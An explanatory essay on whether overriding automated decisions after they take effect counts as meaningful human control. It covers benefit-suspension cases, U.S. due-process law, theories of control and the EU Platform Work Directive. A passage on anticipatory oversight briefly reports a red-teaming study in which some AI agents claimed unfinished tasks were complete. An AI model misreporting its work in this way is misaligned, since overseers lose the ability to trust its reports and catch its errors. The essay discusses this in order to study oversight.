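# Can a human meaningfully override an AI decision after it has taken effect?

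## What is an override after the fact?

An override after the fact is a change that a person makes to an automated decision once it has started to take effect. An automated decision is a choice that software makes about a person or a service. The software may be a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past data, or a program that follows fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers both. Many of the best documented attempts to undo automated decisions concern fixed-rule programs.

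Welfare agencies, tax offices and companies often let an AI decision take effect first and hear objections later. How much an objection can achieve depends mostly on when it arrives and what has happened by then.

### One stopped payment, from decision to repair

In an invented case, Ruth receives £180 in housing support every second Thursday. One Monday night, a program at the benefits agency compares its list of claimants with employers' payroll records. It finds wages under Ruth's insurance number, because an employer mistyped somebody else's, and a fixed rule marks her claim as stopped. Marking the claim is the *decision*, and it hasn't yet changed anything in Ruth's life. On Thursday, the payment run leaves her out. The missed payment is the *execution*, the point at which the decision starts to take effect.

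A letter reaches Ruth on Saturday (*notice*). On Monday she phones and sends in her bank statements (*objection*), and her file joins a queue. On Tuesday her rent payment fails and the bank charges her £20. The following week she misses a second payment. In the fourth week an official opens the file, sees two names against one number (*human review*) and restarts her claim (*reversal*). The agency then pays her £360 in arrears and, if its rules allow, the £20 as well (*repair*). Reversal settles what the agency will do from now on, while repair deals with what has already happened to Ruth. The agency can't undo some of that, such as a month of worrying about the rent.

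Some agencies carry out a decision before notifying the person it affects. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, began a large check of claimants against Home Office travel records to find families who had moved abroad. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. In each case it immediately suspended the payment and then wrote to ask for evidence of residence. The check used record matching, not machine learning, and staff ran the enquiries. The records had known gaps. They showed intended travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure, and people who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned over the Irish land border could appear to be still abroad. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended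 claims as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

HMRC had a reason to stop payments before claimants replied. In its 2024 pilot, 61% of enquiries ended with a finding that the claimant was ineligible, and HMRC estimated that the pilot prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. An agency that waits for every reply keeps paying ineligible claimants, but stopping payments sooner harms those who are eligible.

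For them, the objection can be the longest stage. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) report in *I just wanted to give up* on Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who qualified for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and reversed the denial only after months of pushback. Even Noon, a former bank manager who is good with computers, wanted to give up.

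### Three moments that "after" can mean

People use "after the fact" for at least three different points in a story like Ruth's.

The earliest is after the decision but before its execution, between Monday night and Thursday. An official who catches the mistake here prevents everything, and Ruth may never hear of it. Strictly speaking this is not yet an override after the fact, although an agency may well count it among its corrected errors. New Zealand had cases of this sort in 2026, when the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) wrongly suspended thousands of payments during new annual eligibility checks. In MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry separates suspensions that it resolved before the next payment fell due, which had no effect on payments, from those that delayed the money. Because of a processing backlog it suspended 2,460 people on a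 main benefit, with average arrears of $390. (How far software was to blame is a matter of dispute. The ministry points to a gap in the legislation and to the backlog, while a Green MP blamed automated decision-making, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Another bungle over benefits*. The case is good evidence about timing and weak evidence about software.)

The next moment for an override comes after execution but before the person has felt the effects. For Ruth it runs from Thursday to the following Tuesday. A same-day payment on Friday would have let her rent go through and left only an odd line on her bank statement. The length of this window depends on her savings, not on the software. A claimant with three months' rent in the bank could wait out a slow review, but Tom Evison, an 84-year-old New Zealander with no income besides his pension, could not. He had handed in his documents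 a week before the deadline, and his fortnightly payment still came up about $200 short, "a week's groceries", as he put it in the Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*. The ministry paid him back the following week, which is quick by most standards but was too late to spare him the shortfall.

An override can also come after the person has felt the effects. It can still restart the payments, correct the record and send money, but it cannot change the fact that the rent was late. The only remedy for those past effects is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one that can't be undone, such as a refund of the bank charge.

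### In the loop, on the loop, and review

Three common terms describe when a person is involved. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it is executed, so Ruth's payment continues unless an official looks at the match and agrees to stop it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An official might look through Monday's list of stopped claims and remove the ones that look wrong, but if nobody removes Ruth's, her payment stops. In *human review*, a person re-examines a decision already made, usually because someone contests it.

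HMRC's programme moved a check from the start of the process to the end. In the pilot, before HMRC opened an enquiry or suspended any payments, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain. This check removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff available, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end, when it was too late to prevent wrongful suspensions. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it put a payroll check back at the start and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payment.

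*Human oversight* is a wider term that covers all human monitoring of and intervention in an automated process, at any stage. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems*, which the world's data protection authorities adopted in September 2025, distinguishes it from review. In the resolution, oversight occurs throughout the decision-making process, and review is the part of it that happens afterwards and gives the affected person a chance to put their side. So an agency can truthfully tell Ruth that a human will review her case even if no human has overseen any of it so far. The Assembly doubts that oversight is meaningful when people can seek recourse only after the harm.

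The EDPS concentrates on the stage when the system is running, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. It uses "operator" to mean a trained person who supervises the system and has the authority to override it. When there are too many cases to review individually, operators may check a sample instead. The EDPS counts this as retrospective because the sampled decisions are already in force, and a person whose case falls outside the sample does not benefit from the check.

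### What a late override can do

Once a decision is in force, an override can do four things, and it can do any one of them without the rest.

1. **Stop continuing effects.** Ruth's next payment arrives on time. An agency can do this while still unsure who is right, by paying her until it has finished the review. Where the law makes an appeal hold the decision back in this way, lawyers speak of *suspensive effect*.
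2. **Replace the decision.** The record changes from "stopped" to "entitled". This matters beyond the payment itself, since another office may have used the old entry, for instance to refuse her children free school meals. Such a refusal is a *dependent decision*: it took the earlier one as an input, and it does not necessarily change when the earlier one does.
3. **Compensate.** In a letter to Parliament HMRC wrote that it had apologised to eligible claimants, reinstated their awards and backdated the payments. Money for the trouble itself was scarcer. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. New Zealand paid everyone's arrears and no compensation at all, because the law does not authorise it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*.
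4. **Change future decisions.** The agency alters its program so that a match on the number alone, with a different name, no longer stops a claim.

The fourth is a different kind of act from the other three. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, explains the difference using an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to a single cup. He calls turning the knob an intervention, since the next person still gets the standard brew, and changing the standard brew a reconfiguration. He wants people to record their interventions, because if nearly everyone turns the knob, somebody should change the standard setting.

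That step is easy to miss. In New Zealand, a staff member pointed out on 30 April that pensioners were wrongly losing their winter energy payments. Staff and clients kept raising the problem for three months and were told that the system was operating as the legislation intended, which was technically correct. The ministry treated their reports as individual concerns and saw no wider pattern. Its senior leaders heard of the problem on 13 August.

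Which of the four things an override does also depends on who starts it. The affected person can object or appeal, and normally gets a ruling only on their own case. An official can act without waiting for a complaint. For example, after HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check in autumn 2025, it restored some payments automatically, and by mid-November it had done so for around 40% of the eligible claimants. An operator can halt the run, which protects people who do not yet know they are on the list. A court can set aside Ruth's decision, and if it finds the underlying rule unlawful, its judgment may help everyone the agency treated the same way, though few people would go to court over £360.

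### When the software sets everyone's outcome together

Ruth's case is convenient because her claim is a yes-or-no question, and the agency can change the answer without affecting any other claimant. This is not true of an *optimisation*, which is a computation that sets many outcomes together to best meet a stated objective. Examples include assigning school places and timing traffic lights.

An invented example shows the difference. Three children need places at three schools, each school has one place left, and software picks the assignment with the lowest total travel time. The software has the wrong address for Ben, one of the children. The table gives the minutes each child would travel.

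| Child | North | South | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben (wrong address) | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Ben (right address) | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Carl | 20 | 25 | 30 |

With the wrong address for Ben, the lowest total travel time is 65 minutes, with Aisha at South, Ben at North and Carl at East. Ben's parents rightly complain, because he lives ten minutes from East and now travels 35. But Carl has that place, and his record had no error. If an official swaps the two boys, the true total falls from 85 minutes to 50. If the official instead corrects the address and runs the program again, the total falls to 45, but all three children move, including Aisha, who goes to North although her family never objected.

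So nobody can judge whether the decision about Ben was correct without considering the other two. Before term starts, the official can easily run the program again. Once the children have settled in, each improvement for Ben disrupts somebody else. Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand. He puts interventions in several interdependent cases at the top because the person who intervenes has to foresee the side effects. He bases his ranking on reasoning rather than experiments, but the school example suggests that he is right about this part.

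We therefore don't learn much from being told that a person can override an automated decision. In Ruth's fourth week, an official could still save her next payment and refund a bank charge, but could do nothing about the rent day she had already missed. In Ben's case, what an official can do depends on two other families. For any such arrangement, we need to ask which effects each kind of override can still change.

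## Can control exercised afterwards count as meaningful human control?

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was central to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The campaigners wanted to rule out the limited kind of control held by someone who presses "fire" whenever a prompt appears. Timing matters with weapons because people killed by a missile strike cannot appeal against it afterwards. As early as 2016, a briefing by Roff and Moyes for the UN talks required "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention" (quoted in Calvert, 2025, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*).

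*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) shows that the phrase has since spread to automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Many outcomes in civilian life are at least partly reversible, so late control is no longer obviously worthless. No agreed definition settles the question either. The most developed account, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*, neither of which includes a deadline for exercising control.

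### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature of a room and is unaffected by the humidity. In Ruth's case, the program tracked the mistyped insurance number. It would have stopped her claim whether or not the wages were hers, so it did not track the relevant reason.

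But the test may need to cover more than the program. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a "system" in this theory includes the people and institutions around the software. If we count the agency's phone line, its queue of files and the official who reads them, then the system did respond to Ruth's bank statements, but it took four weeks. A thermometer that showed last month's temperature would also vary with the temperature, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to wear a coat. Tracking therefore needs a time limit, which the definition leaves out. The natural limit is when the harm begins, which for Ruth was the Tuesday her rent payment failed.

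The limit also depends on which reasons we mean. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are narrow and close to an action, from *distal* reasons, which are broader and further away, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can respond to every reason to brake or merge and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. In Ruth's case, the fact that the wages belonged to somebody else is a proximal reason for paying her. The agency presumably also has distal reasons, for instance that no eligible tenant should fall behind on rent because of a clerical error. An official who restarts the claim in week four acts on the proximal reason, but by then the agency has already failed on that distal one. Other distal reasons can still be satisfied after the delay. If the aim is for each claimant to receive the right total over the year, paying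 £360 in arrears fully achieves it.

Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons may not single out one best action. An agency deciding whether to keep paying during an enquiry has to weigh public money against hardship, and two sensible officials may weigh them differently. So a reviewer who reverses a decision hasn't always found a mistake.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. After an automated Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators were responsible. Kozlovski points out that simply naming the safety driver as responsible would not achieve tracing, because the responsible person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act.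 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise want a person's responsibility to match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the official who opens Ruth's file in week four can answer for what happens from then on, but responsibility for the missed rent falls to whoever decided that the agency would stop payments first and read objections later.

### The case against late control

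The argument that an override after the fact is no control at all can be put in three lines.

1. Control over an effect requires the power to make a difference to it.
2. An override after execution cannot change effects that have already occurred.
3. So an override after execution gives no control over those effects.

The first premise requires the power to make a difference, whether or not anyone uses it. A supervisor who watches a system all day and would have stopped any faulty output, but never needs to, is therefore not a counterexample. She makes no difference to any output, yet most of us would say that she had some control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accept that this kind of watchful non-intervention counts for something, since a defective output *would have been* prevented.

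A harder objection comes from the theory behind tracking and tracing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), describe a learner who steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had tried to go elsewhere. She couldn't have made the car go another way, but she did steer it, and Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control*. If they are right, a person can have control without the power to change the outcome. We can repair the premise by saying that a person controls an effect only if they can change it or brought it about through their own response to reasons. Ruth's reviewer could not change the missed payment and had not brought it about in that way, so the argument still holds with the repaired premise.

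The second premise depends on what we count as an effect and when we say it occurred, though it looks trivial because nobody can change the past. A failed rent payment is an event that is over, while being in arrears is a state that lasts until somebody ends it. Legal status is harder to classify because a court can declare that a decision never had any legal force. In that case, Ruth was entitled all along, even though her landlord still didn't get the money on the Tuesday.

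Baum and Laux judge whether oversight is late by whether a person can intervene before a particular output takes effect, not by how many hours or days have passed. An agency that holds a batch of decisions for a week and releases them after review is overseeing them slowly but in time. The month's notice that HMRC later gave Child Benefit claimants works in the same way. A reviewer who looks at a share trade one second after it goes through is late.

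They add that oversight after this point shapes future behaviour but doesn't change the individual decision. That fits an auditor who reads last week's logs and adjusts a setting. It fits Ruth's case less well, because the official in week four changes the decision about her, and her next payment arrives as a result. The easiest fix is to treat each payment run as a separate output, so that the official is too late for the first two payments but in time for the third.

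So the conclusion is true, but only for effects that have already happened. It does not cover effects that are still going on, such as a stopped claim or a false entry in a record. It also does not cover later decisions, which a person can still influence by correcting the record or changing the rule.

Control exercised afterwards can also affect what happens beforehand, because people who expect a review may act differently. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and an appeal body charges the agency £200 for each wrongful stop it finds. Checking each claim before stopping it would cost £12, or £12,000 in total, and would catch 80 of the 100 mistakes. If every wronged claimant appeals, the check saves £16,000 in charges and the agency has a financial reason to adopt it. If only one in five appeals, the check saves £3,200 and the agency has no such reason. The appeal body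 has the same power to override in both cases, but that power protects people from wrongly losing a payment only in the first.

A fixed-rule program can't expect anything, so review can influence its decisions only through the people who write its rules, and only if they feel the cost. The small amounts that HMRC paid claimants for their trouble would hardly change any agency's calculations. The argument from premises can't rule out that review changes later behaviour, but we need evidence to know how often it does.

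### What lateness takes from a reviewer

A reviewer needs more than a late chance to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
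- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

Lateness reduces causal power first. Sterz and colleagues say that a mere observer can only watch a risk come about, and they warn against "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override is a pseudo-option for a payment that has already failed, even if it works for the next one. Effects pass beyond the reviewer's control one at a time, so the reviewer's causal power over Ruth's case as a whole shrinks gradually.

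Officials often know more about a case as time passes. On the Monday night an official would have seen only a match between two records. By week four the file also held Ruth's bank statements, and the official noticed two names against one number. The agency knew most about the first missed payment when it could no longer do anything about it. This supports late review, but it also supports asking claimants for their documents before stopping the money.

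The effect on the other two conditions is less clear. A reviewer with an afternoon to spend on a file is better placed than an operator with a split second to press a button, and Sterz and colleagues name time pressure as a threat to many kinds of oversight. But an exhausted official with a long queue loses that advantage. Intentions can suffer too. If officials must file a report each time they override an output, some may leave a bad decision alone, and an official whose own office made the mistake has a further reason to overlook it. Whether reviewers judge independently in practice is an empirical question.

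Effectiveness comes in degrees on this account, and how much is enough depends on the context. Under the same account, the first three conditions together also amount to moral responsibility. A reviewer who receives the file after the harm is complete is therefore not responsible for it, which seems right, though this doesn't mean nobody is.

### What people want control for

Whether late control is good enough also depends on why people want a human involved. Five purposes are common in the debate, and an override after the fact serves some of these purposes much better than others.

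**Safety and accuracy** is the most common reason for wanting human control. For this purpose, the human should step in at whatever point measurements show leads to the fewest errors and the least harm. A late override can correct a record and prevent the next harm, but it can't protect anyone from harm that has already happened. Its value therefore ranges from considerable, when the decision sets a monthly payment, to none, when it leads to a fatal dose of a drug.

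Delay is less of a problem for establishing responsibility. An investigator can find out afterwards why the agency stopped one claim and not another, and a court can assign liability years later. The investigator needs records and somebody who had a real role at the time. None of this strictly requires overriding the decision. For example, a reviewer can determine who was responsible for a wrongful arrest even though the detention can't be undone.

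For **dignity**, the timing is close to decisive. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it wrong for a machine to kill a person without a human making the final choice, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. They won't be reassured if a human endorses the killing afterwards. The demand is weaker in a benefits case, where a claimant may well regain some standing when an official listens to her and apologises. But if the wrong was that no person considered her before the money stopped, an official can acknowledge that wrong at a later hearing but can't remove it.

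Democratic engagement covers two different wishes. People may want to consent to how an institution treats them, and they must give that consent before the decision takes effect. They may also want to question a decision and have it changed, as when a prisoner challenges the risk score behind a parole refusal. A late override can serve the second wish, and political philosophers have based an account of control on the ability to contest decisions.

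The remaining purpose is **institutional stability**, meaning that people trust an institution more when they see a human in charge. Late review can serve this purpose cheaply, because the appearance of control may be enough. That is a reason for suspicion, since an institution that only wants to look accountable has good reason to choose an appeals page over paying for a check before each decision.

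### Citizens as editors

The best case for control exercised afterwards comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit's work on government. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when somebody holds arbitrary power over them, even if that person treats them well. Governments need power, and Pettit argues that people must be able to contest decisions effectively to keep that power from being arbitrary. He doesn't rely on consent because hardly anyone consents to each decision.

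He sets three conditions: officials must decide on the basis of reasons that others can examine and dispute, people from every part of society must have a channel for objecting, and a forum must hear objections properly and be able to act on them. *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000) compares the two halves of democracy to writing and editing. Citizens act as indirect authors when they elect a government and as editors when they contest what it does.

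The comparison with a newspaper editor is a serious reply to the argument from premises. An editor writes little of the paper and may leave most articles untouched, but has a good deal of control over what appears, partly because reporters know who will read their copy. But an editor normally reads an article before it is published, and afterwards the most anyone can do is print a correction. Editing is therefore a good model for an appeal that suspends a decision, and for a policy that will run for years, but a poorer one for a single payment that has already failed.

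Pettit wants procedural limits on how officials decide, consultation before they decide, and appeals afterwards. An agency that offers only appeals has adopted just one of these three measures. Pettit also refuses to give each citizen a veto, because almost every policy hurts someone and government would stall. A citizen who challenges a decision can therefore lose, but on his account she remains free as long as the process was fair.

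*On the People's Terms* (2012) sets a stricter standard. Influence becomes control only when it pushes government in a direction that people can accept. Popular control must also be equally shared, independent of the goodwill of those in power, and strong enough that people can put decisions that go against them down to bad luck. Marie Noon's long fight over her Medicaid denial fares badly by this standard, because citizens don't share a right equally if it works mainly for people with her persistence and skills.

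Critics make the same point against Pettit himself. John McCormick, in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), objects that Pettit leaves too much of the contesting to judges and other elite bodies and too little to ordinary people. Richard Bellamy argues in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) that courts hear only those who can bring a case, and that judges whom nobody can remove may become another source of arbitrary power. He trusts equal votes more. Both objections are strong against an appeals system that few people can use, but they don't show that the power to contest is useless. A claimant whose payment was wrongly stopped can't wait for an election. Pettit seems too generous only if we read him as defending appeals alone, which he doesn't.

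### Rules set before an agent acts

Some AI systems don't produce an obvious decision to contest. *AI agents* pursue a goal by taking many steps, such as sending messages and using other software, with little supervision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that oversight of such systems can't be purely *reactive*, by which they mean intervening in an agent's actions in real time or afterwards.

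Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a professor who leads a research group. Approving each message would save her little work over writing them herself, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she finds problems too late. Over one week the agent declines a number of meetings for decent reasons, such as a taken slot or a request at short notice. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose most of their supervision. No single refusal is clearly wrong, and overriding any one of them would not fix the problem. In the terms used earlier, the agent tracked the proximal reasons but failed to track a distal one, her commitment to teaching.

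They therefore want her to write down a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments it must weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. The inspection matters because she may not know she cares about short-notice requests from students until she sees them disappear.

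This *anticipatory oversight* still includes late correction. The agenda determines when a human steps in during the work, and each inspection improves the next version. But the person's main influence now comes from the rules, and an override catches what the rules missed. The same holds for much simpler software. A rule against stopping a claim because of a match on the number alone would have protected Ruth better than any appeal.

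Baum and colleagues' proposal is philosophical, and they report no trial of it. They acknowledge how far current technology falls short. They cite a red-teaming study in which researchers deliberately provoked failures in live agents, and some agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. Someone who checked those agents' work through the agents' own reports would not learn that the tasks were unfinished. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents can't meet the requirements, people should delay deploying them.

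### Is answering for an outcome a kind of control?

Suppose the professor does everything right and the agent still exposes a confidential draft, in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. They call this *strict moral answerability*, borrowing "strict" from the law, where some offences require neither intention nor negligence. Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people with standing to demand one, such as the colleague whose draft it was. It doesn't necessarily mean deserving blame, since she may be able to justify what happened, or to admit that something went wrong and show why she isn't at fault.

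The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to, and an unforeseeable harm gives them none. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Although the professor had no chance to stop this particular leak when it happened, she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general, and taking precautions is already a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

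Even if we accept Kiener's reply, answerability doesn't amount to control. The reply was designed for cases in which the person lacked control over the particular harm, and the authors acknowledge that delegating to an agent that handles dozens of items an hour means giving up control of each one. The professor is answerable because she had control earlier, when she set the rules. Kiener's reply doesn't apply to someone who had no such earlier opportunity. The head of Ruth's agency can therefore owe Ruth an answer about the missed rent, but the official who opened her file in week four cannot owe one in the same sense.

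An answer may also change nothing. Ruth could receive a full and honest account of the mistyped number and still be £20 out of pocket, because answerability does not settle who must compensate her. Answerability contributes to control only indirectly, when people take more care because they know they will have to explain themselves, or when the answer gives someone else grounds to change the rule.

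Baum and colleagues recognise that their scheme could create an *illusion of control*. Written agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions look like control whether or not anyone uses them to change what the agent does. They offer three safeguards. A real agenda contains reasons and exceptions rather than a flat checklist. A real inspection examines patterns across many actions. The person in charge stays answerable even if they completed all the paperwork. Baum and colleagues claim only that these features make an illusion easier to spot, and even that depends on outsiders with the standing and resources to look, whom the scheme doesn't provide.

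An agency could test tracking more directly by planting a hundred test files with a known mistake, alongside a hundred that are identical except for the mistake, and counting how many of the faulty ones its reviewers correct before the next payment is due. If the reviewers treat both groups the same, they have no control over that kind of error, however good their records look. If they make corrections only after the payment date, they can control whether the recipient is paid the arrears, but not whether the money arrives in time for rent.

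## When does the law require human review before a decision takes effect?

Few laws require a person to check an automated decision before it takes effect, and those that do mostly concern decisions that can take away someone's livelihood. Other laws let the affected person delay enforcement by appealing, or provide for human review only after the decision takes effect. Some of these rules are decades older than AI and apply whether a clerk, a fixed-rule program or a machine-learning model made the decision.

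### A human before execution

The classic argument for review before a decision takes effect comes from a case about human caseworkers. In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible for welfare discussed it with them and then made a recommendation to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed that the person was ineligible, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to request a review by a more senior official and submit a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent state officer, and received the arrears if they won.

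So three officials had considered a contested case before the decision took effect, whereas none had in Ruth's. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), five of the eight U.S. Supreme Court justices still found the procedure unconstitutional, because the recipient could not speak to the official who made the final decision. The U.S. Constitution forbids states to take property without "due process of law", and the city did not dispute that this covered welfare. The majority required a hearing *before* the payments stopped, though it need not resemble a trial. The recipient must know the reasons in time, speak in person, question hostile witnesses and be free to bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

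The majority gave two reasons for requiring a hearing before welfare payments stop. An eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait, and back pay would come too late to help. They would also struggle to fight an appeal while looking for food and rent money, so the quality of a late hearing would suffer too. The justices accepted that the state would keep paying some ineligible people until their hearings and would probably never recover that money.

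Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people who had never been eligible, including frauds. He expected officials to respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them. This is a serious objection because applicants who wait longer for a first payment also go without money, and no hearing helps them.

Six years later the Court refused to extend the rule to disability benefits. In March 1972 a state agency sent a questionnaire to a disabled worker named Eldridge, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. He disputed this in writing. In July the Social Security Administration told him that his benefits would stop after that month. He could have an oral hearing only after they stopped.

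Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for a six-to-two majority that this was enough. He set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes something away:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra safeguards would cost.

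The table applies the factors to both benefits.

| Factor | Welfare (*Goldberg*) | Disability benefit (*Mathews*) |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Only people in need qualify, so a wrongful stop may leave them with nothing | Need is not a condition, and savings, family earnings or welfare may fill the gap |
| Risk of error and value of a hearing | Cases often depend on whether a witness is truthful, and many recipients cannot put their case well in writing | Cases mostly depend on medical reports, which doctors write, and the recipient can see the evidence and answer it in writing |
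| Government's interest | More hearings, and payments to ineligible people in the meantime | Much the same |

The government's interest hardly differs between the columns, so the other two factors have to explain the different results.

Powell's argument about the private interest is weaker than the table suggests. He conceded that more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing, that a person too disabled to work could hardly take a temporary job, and that the hardship "may be significant". He still thought a disabled worker's need was likely to be less than a welfare recipient's, partly because a worker who became poor enough could claim welfare. Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, replied in dissent that Eldridge had reportedly lost the family's home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children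 were sleeping in one bed. Powell was comparing types of benefit, and a rule based on that comparison will always fail some people whose circumstances are not typical.

The argument about error is stronger. An oral hearing helps more when a decision depends on a witness's credibility than when it depends on medical evidence such as an X-ray. The two sides cited reversal rates for the agency's decisions that ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among certain appealed cases. Powell gave neither figure much weight because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

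In *Mathews*, the Court allowed the agency to postpone only the oral hearing until after it stopped Eldridge's benefits. Before they stopped, he had received the provisional finding with reasons, had been free to see the evidence and had sent his reply. HMRC's Child Benefit check in 2025 offered claimants less than this, because it suspended payments before writing to them.

If American law had covered Ruth, she would have had a good claim under either case. Her support depends on need, as welfare did in *Goldberg*. But her file's mistake was listing two names under one number, which anyone could show on paper, so a letter and a week to reply might have served her nearly as well as a hearing. The second factor is also easier to estimate for software than for caseworkers, because a program repeats its mistakes. An agency can run a new matching rule on a few hundred old cases and count how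 often it wrongly stops support, with and without an extra check.

The American rule binds only public authorities. For private companies a legislature has to write the requirement, and the EU has done so for people who find work through apps. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers couriers, drivers, cleaners and translators, among others. Under its Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to them. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a press release from the campaign group, describes this as a ban on firing by algorithm. Software may still monitor the courier, collect the evidence and recommend the suspension. (Whether somebody who approves a list of recommendations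 has really taken a decision is a separate problem, which courts have had to face.)

For other important decisions, such as refusing to pay for a job, the directive relies on later correction. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The line between decisions reviewed before and after they take effect resembles the one in *Goldberg*. A platform can pay a missing fee later, but a courier with no account earns nothing from that app in the meantime.

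Most couriers in Europe can't rely on this yet. A directive requires governments to pass laws, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, an article on the Hungarian news site 444. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted only three states that had passed the required laws, not including Lithuania, and eight that hadn't published a draft.

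Germany was one of the eight. Its upper house had passed a non-binding resolution in September asking the government to present a bill soon, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the labour ministry was still promising a draft, according to dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for a similar delay over the whistle-blower directive.

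### Execution that waits for the appeal

Under a footnote in *Goldberg*, a state doesn't need to hold a preliminary hearing if it keeps paying benefits until after the full one. Congress later adopted a similar rule for people in Eldridge's position. Since 1983, people whose disability benefits are ending on medical grounds have been able to ask for payments to continue until an agency judge has heard their appeal. If they lose, they may have to repay the money.

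German administrative law goes further by suspending a decision by default when the person affected objects to it. Suppose a German city orders Anna to take down her garden shed by 1 June. If she objects within a month of receiving the order, section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure suspends it automatically, without anyone first assessing whether her objection has merit. The shed stays up while the city reconsiders and, if she sues, while the court hears the case. The suspension ends when the order becomes final or, if she loses in the first court, normally three months after the deadline for setting out the grounds of a further appeal.

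Such a rule greatly benefits people affected by automated decisions, because a human reviews the decision before it is carried out and can therefore prevent all of the harm. A slow review no longer hurts the person who objected, and an agency that wants to carry out its decision has a reason to review it quickly.

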